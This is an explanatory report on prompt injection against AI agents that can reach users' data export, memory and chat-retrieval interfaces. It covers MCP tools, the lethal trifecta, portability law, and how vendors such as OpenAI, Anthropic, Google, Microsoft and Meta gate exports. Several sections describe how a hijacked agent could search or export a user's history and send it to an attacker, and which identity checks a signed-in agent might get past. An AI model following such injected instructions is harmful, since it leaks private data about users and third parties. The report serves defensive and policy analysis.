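# Data export and memory interfaces as targets for prompt-injected AI agents

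## How an AI agent can be turned against its user's data

Data portability is a person's ability to copy the records an online service holds about them to another service. Several laws now require companies to offer this, and companies have built export interfaces (pages, file requests or programming interfaces) that return a user's stored data in bulk. AI assistants similarly store notes about their users and logs of past conversations, which can be retrieved through a memory interface (a tool, a page or sometimes just a question typed to the assistant).

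Companies built data export and memory interfaces on the assumption that whoever uses them is acting for the person whose data it is. AI agents make that assumption less reliable. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read, fetch and send things on a user's behalf, with the user's own permissions. Because text the agent reads can also influence what it does, someone with no access to an account can sometimes use the account holder's agent to get data from that account.

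Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page about mortgage rates. The assistant can open web addresses and search the user's past conversations, including one about a medical test and one about a dispute with an employer. It does not need either conversation to write the summary, but it can read both.

### Agents, tools and the Model Context Protocol

A language model by itself only produces text. The rest of an agent is ordinary software around the model, which developers call a harness. *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026), from the Data Transfer Initiative, a non-profit that works on portability, describes the harness as everything except the trained model: tools, memory, working files, and the guardrails meant to limit what the agent does. The harness also fills the context window, the text the model works from at any moment. Beyond its trained weights, the model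 has nothing else to work from, so the user's request, the stored memories and the mortgage page all reach it in the same form.

To use tools, the model needs a list of them that gives each tool's name, description and expected inputs. The model writes a structured request, the harness executes it, and the result goes back into the context window, where it may influence what the model does next. In the mortgage case, one call opens the page and the model then writes its summary. Searching the chat history would take one more call of the same kind.

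The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, gives agents a common way to reach tools that other companies run. A service sets up an MCP server, and the agent's software, called the client, requests the server's list of tools. The model picks a tool, and the client sends the call. The current specification, *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on its understanding of the context and the user's prompts. The protocol's July release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February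 2026, and a growing share of these tools take actions.

### Prompt injection

Now suppose someone who controls part of the mortgage page, such as its owner or a commenter, adds text asking AI agents for the user's past conversations. If the assistant complies, this is prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in content an agent reads and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The assistant is now a hijacked agent, which follows injected instructions while still holding its user's permissions. The attacker can do this without a password or any contact with the user.

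The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the comparison is dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C explained that programmers can fix the underlying cause of SQL injection because a database engine treats commands and data differently. A properly written query keeps the two apart whatever the visitor types. A language model doesn't separate commands from data. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

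Developers label which parts of the context window are the user's request and which are tool output, and they train models to give the user's words more weight. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined models' internal states and found that models identify the speaker by a passage's writing style, even when the label contradicts it. Filters for suspicious phrases are also limited, because an attacker can reword a request endlessly. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the kind of deception con artists use on people.

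Experts disagree about how far better training can close the gap. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved" (Fortune, 2025). Six months later, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software-security foundation, still called it an "unresolved problem" in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026). Models have nevertheless improved a great deal. According to Anthropic's figures, reported by The Decoder, no attack on its model Claude Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios, and on a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. At these rates, an attack is unlikely to succeed against one user with one mortgage page, but an attacker whose page thousands of agents will read could still succeed against some of them. Nor can a fixed set of scenarios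 cover phrasings that nobody has tried yet.

### The lethal trifecta

A hijacked agent can steal data only if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally, according to *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) by Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. The mortgage assistant meets all three conditions. Its user's chat history is private, and a stranger wrote the page. Its tool for opening web addresses also serves as an outgoing channel, a route by which an agent's output or requests can reach an outside party, because every request passes some information to whoever runs the site.

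The theft fails if any one element is missing. An assistant that cannot search past conversations has nothing of value to send, even when hijacked. An attacker has no way to instruct an assistant that reads only what its user wrote. Without an outgoing channel, the assistant might still retrieve the conversation about the medical test, but the text would get no further than the user's own screen. It could still mislead the user or delete something, but it could not carry out exfiltration, the movement of private data to someone who is not entitled to it.

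Removing any one element of the combination also removes useful features, which is why the combination is so common. An assistant that never reads strangers' text, for example, cannot summarise a web page. Willison found that vendors have mostly responded to reported thefts by closing the outgoing channel. This works while one vendor controls the whole product, but MCP encourages users to mix tools from different sources, and then no single vendor can break up the combination. There are also many possible outgoing channels, since any tool that can make a web request, load an image or offer a link may serve as one. An email account supplies two of the elements because it holds private messages and accepts mail from anybody.

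When the user needs an outgoing channel, permissions alone cannot stop leaks through it. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a paper on restricting the authority that agents pass to one another, proves that a monitor ignoring both the content and the amount of what an agent sends cannot prevent leaks to an authorised destination that outsiders can see.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew a version of this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Engineers had given a compiler permission to write to files in its home directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system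 allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, but no way to indicate which one it was using for a given write. The write would have failed on the user's authority alone. Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a single reference that both identifies a resource and grants access to it. To get output in a particular file, a user must give the compiler a capability for that file, which is possible only if the user has one.

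The mortgage assistant is a deputy in much the same position. Its authority over the chat history comes from the user, but the request to use it comes from the page. Tymshare's engineers could change their system so that the compiler declared whose authority it was using, but David C regards language models as "inherently confusable" and argues for limiting the damage, since no fix is in sight. David C finds one rule attractive, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. Under this rule, the assistant would lose access to the chat history when it opened the mortgage page, because the page's author has no right to see that history.

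A hijacked agent is a "confused deputy" in Hardy's broad sense. The Model Context Protocol (2026) security documentation uses the phrase more narrowly, for attacks on servers that relay requests to a third company's service, in which the attacker uses stolen authorisation codes.

### Identity, permission and intent

An assistant commonly reaches data at another service through OAuth, a standard for delegated access. Without such a standard, an outside application needs the user's password, which gives it far more access than it needs until the user changes the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a service that prints photos. The user logs in at a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request. That server issues the printing service an access token, a string that stands for a particular lifetime and scope (the data or actions the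 permission covers, here the user's photos). The photo site checks the token and, if it is valid, serves the request. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes authorisation optional and uses a later version, OAuth 2.1. Under its authorisation rules, clients should request only the scopes they need and seek more when a task calls for them.

This is a large improvement on shared passwords, but it does not establish whether the user wants a particular request. A login check can hide this gap by treating separate questions as one. Authentication establishes who is asking, authorisation establishes what they may do, and intent concerns whether the user wants this action now. Surapani and colleagues stress that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack delegated authority for a specific request. The mortgage assistant shows that these questions can have different answers, because the same search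 of the chat history has two different causes.

| Question | What usually settles it | The user asks for an old conversation | Text on the page triggers the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: who is asking? | A login or token | The user's assistant | The user's assistant |
| Permission: what may they do? | The token's scope | Search past conversations | Search past conversations |
| Intent: does the user want this now? | A confirmation prompt, if there is one | Yes | No |

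An agent stealing data because of an injected prompt has the same identity and permissions as one doing what the user asked, so a server that checks only those cannot tell the two apart. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the problem this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, describes the job of the server that issues tokens as answering "who is this and what were they granted", which leaves out intent.

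Software has no direct access to what a user wants, so the obvious substitute is to ask. MCP's specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and that clients show the user a call's inputs before sending it, expressly to avoid data exfiltration. The specification requires access controls on the server, but a developer with a reason to leave out user confirmation can do so and still conform to the protocol.

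### One call in place of many

How much data a hijacked agent can take depends on what each permitted call returns. If a user has 2,000 past conversations and the search tool returns ten at a time, copying them all takes 200 calls. Before the agent finishes, the model may drop the injected task, the server may block it for calling too often, or the user may wonder why a summary is taking so long. If each call independently had a 98% chance of success, all 200 would succeed less than 2% of the time. An interface that returns the whole archive needs only one call, so the attacker would get everything 98% of the time. These figures are invented, and an attacker can do harm with a single conversation, but the advantage of bulk export does not depend on the exact numbers.

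Common controls do little to stop a hijacked agent from taking a user's whole history at once. MCP requires servers to limit the rate of tool calls, but a complete export may take only one call. A scope that covers chat history may cover every past conversation. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and identified limits on aggregated access as one of the two main remaining gaps in agent authorisation. A company also cannot simply make its export smaller, because the user is asking for a reasonably complete copy.

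## What portability laws require companies to hand over

A portability mandate is a legal duty to give people their data in reusable form, or to send it to a service they choose. The EU has two general ones. Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to nearly every company that handles personal data, and a company can satisfy it with a single file. Article 6(9) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies only to a few very large platforms, but requires them to keep a live connection open for as long as the user wants. This difference matters for theft because a file that takes a week to arrive gives the user some time to notice a request they didn't make.

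### GDPR Article 20

Since May 2018, Article 20 of the GDPR has let people obtain the personal data about themselves that they "provided" to a company, in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format, and pass it to another company. They can also have the first company send the data directly to the second where this is technically feasible. Companies do not have to make their systems compatible, so in practice the right often amounts to a download. The company must respond without undue delay, normally within a month, and usually cannot charge.

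The Article 20 right covers data only if a company processes it by automated means and on the legal basis of the person's consent or a contract with them. It does not cover data processed on a different basis, such as the company's own "legitimate interests".

In guidelines from 2017, the EU's data protection authorities interpreted the word "provided" broadly. They included both what a person types or uploads and data recorded as the person uses a service, such as search history, location and heart rate from a fitness tracker. They excluded what the company infers from such data, such as a credit score.

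### Article 6(9) of the Digital Markets Act

The DMA applies to gatekeepers, large platform companies that the European Commission designates for particular "core platform services". In April 2026, seven gatekeepers had a total of 23 such services, including Google Search, WhatsApp, Instagram, Amazon's marketplace and Apple's iOS, according to the Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). The first gatekeepers had to comply from March 2024.

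Under Article 6(9), a gatekeeper must give users free, "continuous and real-time access" to the data they provided or generated through their activity on the service. It must give the same free access to third parties that the user has authorised to receive the data. These duties apply whatever the gatekeeper's legal basis for holding the data. According to the European Commission, more than 40 companies, most of them small or medium-sized, have built the resulting tools into their products.

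The most detailed official reading of Article 6(9) is a draft from October 2025, the EDPB and European Commission's *Guidelines on the interplay between the DMA and the GDPR*. The EDPB, or European Data Protection Board, brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. Paragraph 107 puts three sorts of data within the duty:

- data the user actively provided, such as sign-up details
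- data the user created on the service or had it create, such as a saved playlist
- data the gatekeeper observed, such as how the user engaged with the service

Gatekeepers must hand over IP addresses, locations and device settings. They must also hand over data that stays on the user's phone, even if they don't use it. They don't have to hand over "derived or inferred data", which they create from the other data.

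Article 6(9) also covers other people's data if the user supplied it or generated it through their own activity. The EDPB and European Commission contrast this with Article 20, which covers only data concerning the person who asks. An export might therefore contain photos of friends or an uploaded address book. Gatekeepers should offer a way to leave such material out, and should warn whoever requests it that they are responsible for how they use it. If a gatekeeper has already identified the other people, it should also give them a link to a dashboard that lists who received their data. The gatekeeper is not responsible for what a recipient does afterwards. Because exports can include other people's data, an attacker who hijacks one person's agent could steal data about people who have never used an agent.

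Users should be able to choose what they export by type (messages but not photos, for example), format and period. A service that prints photos would then have no reason to receive messages. This limits what an honest service takes, but it is a weaker protection against a hijacked agent, because an agent with permission to request everything can select everything.

One request can cover both a user's past data and whatever they generate from then on, and the transfer can continue for as long as the user has an account. As a rule, the gatekeeper should send a reminder only when the chosen period is about to end. Periodic reminders may also be reasonable, particularly for transfers of a year or longer, but no more often than every three months, and users should be able to switch them off. Someone who approved an indefinite transfer by mistake on 1 January might get no reminder until April,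 or none at all. The limit applies to reminders about transfers already under way, and on its face would not stop a gatekeeper from sending a security alert when someone first sets up a transfer. The draft also says that gatekeepers must protect continuous access against unauthorised processing, but it does not specify how.

Gatekeepers have limited freedom to discourage exports. They should make the tools easy to find, document them for outside developers, describe the options neutrally and avoid designs that nudge users towards a particular choice. A screen that warned of identity theft every time someone clicked "export" could conflict with this, even if the company's concern were sincere. How far a gatekeeper may check who is requesting an export is more contested.

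These details could still change. More than 100 organisations and individuals responded to the consultation, according to the European Commission's *Commission and EDPB publish contributions to the consultation* (2026), which gave the last quarter of 2026 as the expected date for the final version. In May a Commission spokesperson repeated the end-of-year target, as reported in Agence Europe's *European Commission to publish guidelines on relationship between DMA and GDPR* (2026). In September the EDPB adopted final guidelines on how the GDPR fits with a different law, the Digital Services Act. Pliauškaitė's *Notes from the IAPP Europe* reviewed November's developments in EU digital policy on 3 December and did not mention the final DMA guidelines, so they had probably not appeared by the start of December. Until they do, the October 2025 draft is a non-binding guide to how the regulators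 read the law.

### Utah and the sector-specific laws

Utah has the most extensive social media portability law in the United States. The Utah Code's *Data portability requirements* (2025), part of the state's Digital Choice Act, took effect on 1 July 2026. When someone requests a copy of their data, a social media service must include their "social graph", the record of whom they are connected to. The copy must be portable as far as technically feasible and readily usable as far as practicable, and the user must be able to pass it to another company without impediment. The current wording may differ, because the provision's published history lists only its 2025 enactment and not HB 408, a 2026 bill to amend the act.

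As worded in 2025, Utah's Digital Choice Act imposes this duty on an assistant only if it is also a social media service. But residents make the request under the state's general consumer privacy law, which is not limited to social media. That law already entitles them to a portable copy of the data they provided to larger companies, including AI providers of sufficient size. The Digital Choice Act mainly adds the social graph to what they can request.

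The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers connected products such as cars, watches and heating systems. Users can obtain the data these products generate, continuously and in real time where that is relevant and technically feasible, and can have it sent to another company, unless that company is a gatekeeper. The act covers virtual assistants only when they interact with a connected product. For example, it covers the record of someone telling a smart speaker to turn down the heating, but not a conversation with the same assistant about a medical test.

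The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers set up "smart data" schemes, sector by sector, that require companies to share customer data with the customer or a third party the customer has authorised. The schemes are modelled on open banking, under which the largest British banks already let authorised apps read account data. Companies in a sector such as energy or telecoms do not have to build an interface under the Act until regulations set up a scheme for that sector.

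In October 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that would have required banks to run interfaces that let authorised apps fetch account data, including at least two years of transactions. Banking groups sued, the Bureau decided to reconsider the rule, and in October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred the Bureau from enforcing it in the meantime. The rule would have capped each authorisation at one year, after which the app would have to ask the customer again, whereas the draft DMA guidelines have no such cap.

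### Whether the DMA covers AI assistants

None of the 23 services on the European Commission's April list is a virtual assistant, although "virtual assistants" is one of the categories of core platform service for which the Commission can designate a company. An assistant may still fall under the DMA if it is part of a service on the list. The Commission's *DMA Review*, a Q&A on the same review, distinguishes AI that is an integral part of a designated service, which the law already covers, from AI that is a distinct service and might need its own designation. An assistant built into Google Search could already be covered. It is less clear whether the law already covers a company's separate chatbot app if the company also offers the chatbot inside its search engine.

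Lawyers disagree about how broadly to read the DMA's existing categories. The law firm Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* argues that "virtual assistants" could be interpreted to include ChatGPT or Claude. A white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics instead emphasises the risk that a stand-alone AI application that fits none of the listed categories escapes the DMA, however large it becomes. Hausfeld's reading gets some support from the definition of a virtual assistant, which describes software that processes a person's requests, including written ones, and on that basis provides access to other services or controls physical devices. A chatbot that only answers questions fits this definition poorly, but it fits much better if it can also book a table or search a mailbox. Giving an assistant the tools that make it an agent therefore also makes it easier to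 designate.

Size is unlikely to keep the largest products from qualifying under the DMA. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes certain financial thresholds and its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, generally for three years running. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure of 159.1 million users for ChatGPT's search function alone. That is more than three times the monthly user threshold, though it doesn't show how many business users ChatGPT has.

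According to the same article, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026, a designation that is easy to confuse with this one. As a result, OpenAI must assess and reduce risks, undergo independent audits, publish transparency reports and give regulators and researchers access to certain data. The designation does not require OpenAI to give users an export interface.

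Under the DMA, the EU has demanded that Google give rival AI agents broader access to Android by July 2027 (BNN Bloomberg, *Google and Apple are clashing with the EU*, 2026). This is an interoperability duty, which concerns how well an outside agent can work with the phone. It does not require any company to export an assistant's memories.

The European Commission said in April that it would assess whether to designate certain AI services as virtual assistants, while leaving the criteria for designation unchanged. If it designated an assistant, the provider would have six months to comply. Article 6(9) would then require the provider to give any service a user authorised continuous access to that user's conversations.

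### Whether memories are provided, observed or inferred

Article 20 is the portability mandate that currently matters for stand-alone assistants in the EU, and it makes no exception for AI. Whether it covers a stored item depends on how that item came about. The categories in paragraph 107 of the draft guidelines are the best available test. They were written for the DMA but are close to the authorities' 2017 reading of Article 20. The table applies them to what the assistant from the mortgage example might store about its user.

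| Stored item | Likely category | Portable? |
|---|---|---|
| The user's messages about a medical test, and an uploaded letter from the hospital | Provided | Yes |
| A note saved because the user said to remember their diet | Provided | Yes |
| Times of use, device settings, IP address | Observed | Yes |
| The assistant's replies | Created at the user's request, arguably | Probably |
| An automatic note that the user has two children, which the user had mentioned | Unsettled | Unclear |
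| An automatic note that the user seems worried about money | Inferred | No |

The automatic note about the children is the hardest case, and a common one, since assistants often write such notes by condensing what users tell them. Paragraph 107 excludes anything a gatekeeper produces by working from what the user supplied, and a summary of someone's conversations fits that description almost exactly. The opposing argument is that the fact came from the user and rewording it changes nothing. The literal wording seems to favor exclusion, but that reading oddly makes the user's own sentence portable but not the assistant's paraphrase of it.

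Whether Article 20 applies can also depend on the provider's legal basis for processing the data. A provider will usually store conversations because its contract with the user requires it. If it instead builds a memory profile on the basis of its legitimate interests, Article 20 would not cover any of the profile, even the parts that repeat the user's words. Article 6(9) applies regardless of the legal basis, but only to designated services.

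Excluding inferred data from portability protects it less than it seems to. Article 15 of the GDPR, the right of access, entitles people to a copy of all the personal data a company holds about them, including its inferences. If the person asks electronically, the copy must be in a commonly used electronic form, but it need not be structured for reuse by another service. A European user can therefore obtain the note about money worries, though not necessarily in a form that a rival assistant could load, which would matter little to a thief. The raw conversations are portable in any case, and anyone who has them can use another language model to produce similar inferences.

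### What companies offer by choice

Under these laws, the provider of a stand-alone assistant must give users in the EU their conversations in machine-readable form and its inferences about them in readable form, normally within a month. None of the laws requires the provider to deliver the archive within minutes, let an agent search years of past conversations in the middle of another task, write out everything the assistant remembers when someone types a question, or accept memories from a competitor. Companies that offer these features do so because users find them useful or to win customers from one another.

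Companies that run designated platforms can decide, within limits, how to secure their data access interfaces, but they cannot withdraw them. Google must provide continuous access to search history, and Meta to activity on Instagram.

An AI provider could almost certainly hold an export for a day before releasing it without breaching Article 20. A gatekeeper with a duty to provide real-time access could not do this as easily. The provider could also stop its agent from searching old conversations while the agent is reading a stranger's web page. This would make the product less convenient but would not affect the user's legal right to a copy.

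## What export and memory interfaces return, and what guards them

Companies return stored data to users by four main routes, some of which the law requires and some of which it does not:

- a settings-page export, which the user requests from an account menu and receives as a file or a link
- a server-to-server portability interface, which moves data directly to an outside service that the company has approved
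- a memory page, where the user can read and copy what an assistant has stored about them
- retrieval inside a conversation, where the assistant searches past chats or lists its memories in reply to a message

An agent can reach some of these routes more easily than others. An assistant retrieves old conversations with its own tools, so a hijacked assistant already has the tools to retrieve them. Companies designed settings and memory pages for people, and an agent can generally use them only through a browser where the user is already signed in. Server-to-server interfaces connect registered companies, and a personal agent normally has no credentials for them.

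### Settings-page exports

A ChatGPT export is a ZIP file of the user's chat history and other account data, with a page for searching it in a browser. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, a signed-in user requests the file in the settings and confirms the request. OpenAI then sends a link by email or text message, which can take up to seven days. The link expires after 24 hours, and the user must be signed in to the same account to download the file. People who cannot sign in can use a separate Privacy Portal, which has its own download instructions. OpenAI says users may need to verify that they own the account, but does not say at which step.

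Claude's export process is similar. According to Anthropic's *Export your Claude data*, users can start an export on the web or in the desktop app, but not on a phone. Anthropic emails the account's address a link that also expires after 24 hours and requires a login. The file includes Claude's memories as well as the conversations, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. OpenAI does not say whether a ChatGPT export includes memories.

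The login requirement protects against anyone who has only the link, such as an agent that can read the user's email but has no access to their ChatGPT or Claude account. It does little against an agent that operates the user's signed-in browser, because neither company mentions asking for the password again. A delay might help more. If the link takes days to arrive, an agent hijacked during a five-minute task will probably have finished by then, but Anthropic tells users to expect only a "small delay".

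OpenAI offers no self-service export on its Business and Enterprise plans. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, members can export their own chats if an owner allows it, and the primary owner can export the whole organisation's data. The organisation-wide export includes incognito chats, which don't appear even in the history of the member who wrote them. An agent working in a primary owner's account could therefore obtain every employee's conversations with a single export.

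Microsoft's Copilot has the simplest export process of the four assistants. Microsoft's *Manage your Copilot activity history in the privacy dashboard* tells users to sign in to the dashboard and select the export, which downloads a spreadsheet of their prompts and Copilot's responses. Separate exports cover Copilot in Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft 365 apps. Microsoft mentions no emailed link, waiting period or further check.

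Users export Gemini data through Takeout, Google's export tool for most of its products. A Takeout archive can contain email, documents, photos and calendars, and Google preselects every product that holds the user's data. Google's *Download your Gemini Apps data* lists Gemini chats, uploads and generated media among the contents of the export, but does not mention the facts a user has asked Gemini to save. Users can leave out whole products, but they cannot limit an archive to a particular period.

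Takeout has a stronger identity check than the exports for ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, at least on paper. When someone downloads an archive, Google asks for the account password unless they have entered it recently, and may add a second step if the account uses two-step verification. This is step-up authentication, which requires fresh proof of identity before a sensitive action even when the user is already signed in. It could stop an agent that can use the user's browser but doesn't have their password. However, because of the exception for recent logins, an agent that starts work just after the user signs in might not face the check.

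Google also allows only five downloads of each archive, which expires after about a week. It may delay or block actions that seem risky. Users in its Advanced Protection Program, an opt-in setting with stricter security, wait two days for an archive and cannot schedule repeated ones. Other users can schedule an archive every two months for a year, or have Google deliver it to Dropbox, OneDrive or Box. Google describes the password check for downloads but does not say whether it applies to these deliveries.

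Meta's Export Your Information tool covers Facebook, Instagram and other accounts. Users can choose the types of information and the dates to include, and they have four days to download the finished file from their account settings. Meta describes exporting as "a password-protected process". The tool also exports records from Meta's assistant, Meta AI, and from its AI glasses. Meta says that users need either the account password or access to the account's email address to request these records. The email option matters for agents because many people connect their AI assistant to their email.

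### Server-to-server portability interfaces

Google's Data Portability API lets an outside service collect a user's data from Google's servers. To authorise this third party, the user starts on its site, signs in to Google if asked, and chooses what to share. According to Google's *Share a copy of your data with a third party*, the user can share data once, for 30 days or for 180 days.

Google's *Call Data Portability API methods* describes the rest of the process, which happens between servers. The service sends an OAuth token whose scopes match the data it wants, and Google begins building an archive, which takes from minutes to days. When the archive is ready, Google returns signed web addresses for downloading it. These expire after six hours, although the data remains available for 14 days. A signed address is a pre-authenticated link, so it works without a further login. That suits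 automatic transfers between servers, but anyone who obtained a copy of the link could download the data until the link expired. ChatGPT and Claude export links, by contrast, require a login.

If the user approved access for 30 or 180 days, the service can request a new export every 24 hours, according to Google's developer *Introduction* to the interface. One 180-day approval could therefore produce about 180 copies. Users can see the connection in their account and withdraw it, but the service keeps whatever it has already collected.

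Much of the protection comes from restricting who may receive data. Google's *Data Portability API Overview* requires developers to verify their identity, submit a privacy policy, explain how they will use the data and record a demonstration video. They must repeat this process every year, and the most sensitive scopes also require a security assessment. Google's *Data Portability API user data and developer policy* forbids developers to request data their product doesn't need and requires an affirmative action from the user, such as ticking a box. An agent in a signed-in browser might be able to tick that box, but the data would go to a service that Google had reviewed, not to an address the attacker chose.

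The interface covers Chrome, Maps, Play, Search, Shopping and YouTube. It doesn't cover Gemini, so Takeout remains the documented way to export Gemini conversations in bulk. Google offers the interface in the EU, Switzerland and the UK, and excludes anyone enrolled in Advanced Protection.

Under the "push model" in Meta's *Data Portability* documentation, the user starts a transfer on Meta's platform, and Meta's servers send the data to the chosen service. Meta reviews services before listing them as destinations. The user enters a password when setting up the transfer, which then repeats without further action. Meta offers schedules as frequent as once a day for three years, so a single approval could lead to more than a thousand transfers.

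People have good reasons to want frequent exports. The Data Transfer Initiative describes Helmit, a German app that uses exports from Meta and other platforms to check children's accounts for signs of grooming or severe bullying. It scans the messages on the family's own device and alerts parents only when it finds a threat. One export a year would be of little use to such an app.

Users need a way to find out about recurring transfers they did not set up. Meta introduced monthly digest notifications for its export tool in April 2026. If regulators treat these digests as reminders about a continuing transfer, the draft DMA guidelines would not allow them as often as monthly.

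The table compares the documented features. The companies' instructions don't discuss agents, so the last column is an inference from the steps they describe.

| Interface | What it returns | Who can start it | Fresh identity check | Delivery and duration | How an agent could reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT export, OpenAI | Chats and other account data | Users on personal and some education plans | Possible check of account ownership; no mention of a password | Link by email or text within 7 days; lasts 24 hours; requires login | Signed-in browser, after a wait |
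| Claude export, Anthropic | Chats, account data and memories | Individual users; business members if an owner allows it | No mention | Emailed link; lasts 24 hours; requires login | Signed-in browser, after a short wait |
| Copilot export, Microsoft | Prompts and responses | Users with a personal Microsoft account | No mention | Immediate file download; no mention of a time limit | Signed-in browser |
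| Takeout, Google | Data from most Google products, including Gemini chats | Account holders, unless an administrator prevents it | Password, unless recently entered; sometimes a second step | Link or cloud storage; about 7 days and 5 downloads | Signed-in browser, if it gets past the check |
| Export Your Information, Meta | Content, activity and information Meta collects | Account holders | Password | Download within 4 days, or repeated transfers for up to 3 years | Signed-in browser, if it gets past the check |
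| Data Portability API, Google | Chosen data from six products | Users, from an approved service's site | Possible Google login | Links last 6 hours; access is for one copy, 30 days or 180 days | Through an approved service |

Help pages are good evidence of how a company intends a feature to work, but they can't show whether someone could get around a check. They may also leave out some checks. Microsoft, for instance, might ask for a password in circumstances it doesn't describe.

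The instructions are also sometimes inconsistent. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* tells people leaving Claude to select a date range for their export, an option that Anthropic's own instructions omit. Meta's steps for sending Meta AI data to another service require a password in the mobile app, but for the website they say only that the user "may need" one. Finding out whether an export interface withstands a hijacked agent requires testing it with one.

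### Memory pages

All four assistants have a page where users can review stored memories, but some pages show more than others. Claude sorts its memories into topics, and users can open any topic to read, correct or delete it. ChatGPT's newer memory system shows a summary. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary may omit details that ChatGPT can still use, and the system can draw on past chats, uploaded files and content from connected apps such as Gmail. A user who checks the page could therefore underestimate what the assistant can access.

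Gemini has a page that lists what users have asked it to remember, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Microsoft lets Copilot users view their saved memories and delete them one at a time or all at once. None of the companies mentions asking for a password before showing these pages.

Anthropic limits what enters Claude's memory. By default, Claude doesn't store topics such as health, religion or politics, though users can choose to include them. Claude doesn't save some information, including government ID numbers and criminal history, even if the user asks it to. These limits don't apply to the chats themselves. If the user from the mortgage example had discussed a medical test with Claude, the memory page would probably not mention it, but the full conversation would remain in the chat history.

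Deleting that conversation may not remove everything either, because in ChatGPT and Claude a memory can outlast the chat it came from. Microsoft describes the same behaviour in the business version of Copilot. To remove something fully, users have to delete both the chat and the memory.

### Retrieval inside a conversation

Claude users on paid plans can ask about an earlier discussion in ordinary words and Claude will search for it, a feature that is on by default. When Willison examined the feature in September 2025, one tool searched past conversations for relevant material and another listed recent chats, with date filters and pagination. A hijacked agent could use such tools without opening a settings page or waiting for an email.

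Retrieval from past chats has become a standard feature. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026) reported in February that Google was extending it to free users worldwide. Gemini can draw on old conversations without the user mentioning them, and ChatGPT also looks for relevant context when it determines that this would improve a response. Microsoft invited users of an older Copilot app to ask what information it had about them. Microsoft's instructions for the version released in August 2026 describe the settings page but not this kind of question.

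| Assistant | What it can draw on | What the user sees when it does |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, OpenAI | Past chats, memories, files and connected apps, depending on plan and region | A list of sources, which may be incomplete |
| Claude, Anthropic | Memories; also past chats on paid plans | For chat searches, a visible tool call and links to the original chats |
| Gemini, Google | Saved information and past chats | Usually a label for saved information, which is sometimes wrong |
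| Copilot, Microsoft | Saved memories | No mention |

None of the four companies describes checking the user's identity again before retrieval. Such a check would be hard to add without spoiling the feature, since few people want to type a password each time an assistant recalls a detail such as their diet. The visible traces in the table help an attentive user notice an unexpected search, but only after the assistant has read the results.

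Remembered details can also leave the conversation in normal use. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may add relevant details, such as a user's location or diet, to its web searches. This improves restaurant suggestions, but it also means that software that detects data theft can't treat every outgoing request containing personal information as an attack.

Some settings prevent the assistant from using old data. In a Claude chat started with memory off, the assistant neither uses its memories nor searches past chats. ChatGPT offers temporary chats that don't use existing memories. But in both products the user has to choose the setting before the conversation begins, and most people asking for a summary of a web page have no reason to think of it. Anthropic also built in one such restriction by designing Claude not to search any chat that used the user's linked financial accounts.

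### Importing memories from another assistant

Anthropic and Google both help people switch assistants by having them ask the old assistant what it remembers. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* provides a plain-English request for a list of everything an assistant has stored about the user or learned from past conversations. The user pastes this request into their old assistant, then pastes the reply into Claude, which turns it into memories of its own. Google's import feature for Gemini works in much the same way. Anthropic also tells users that they can export Claude's memories by asking for them word for word.

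The conversation therefore becomes a way to export data without export permission. To import memories into Google's Gemini, a ChatGPT user only has to ask ChatGPT a question, and the answer arrives in seconds. Gemini also accepts full chat histories as ZIP files of up to 5 GB, but the user first has to get that file from OpenAI through an emailed link, which requires a login and has a 24-hour limit.

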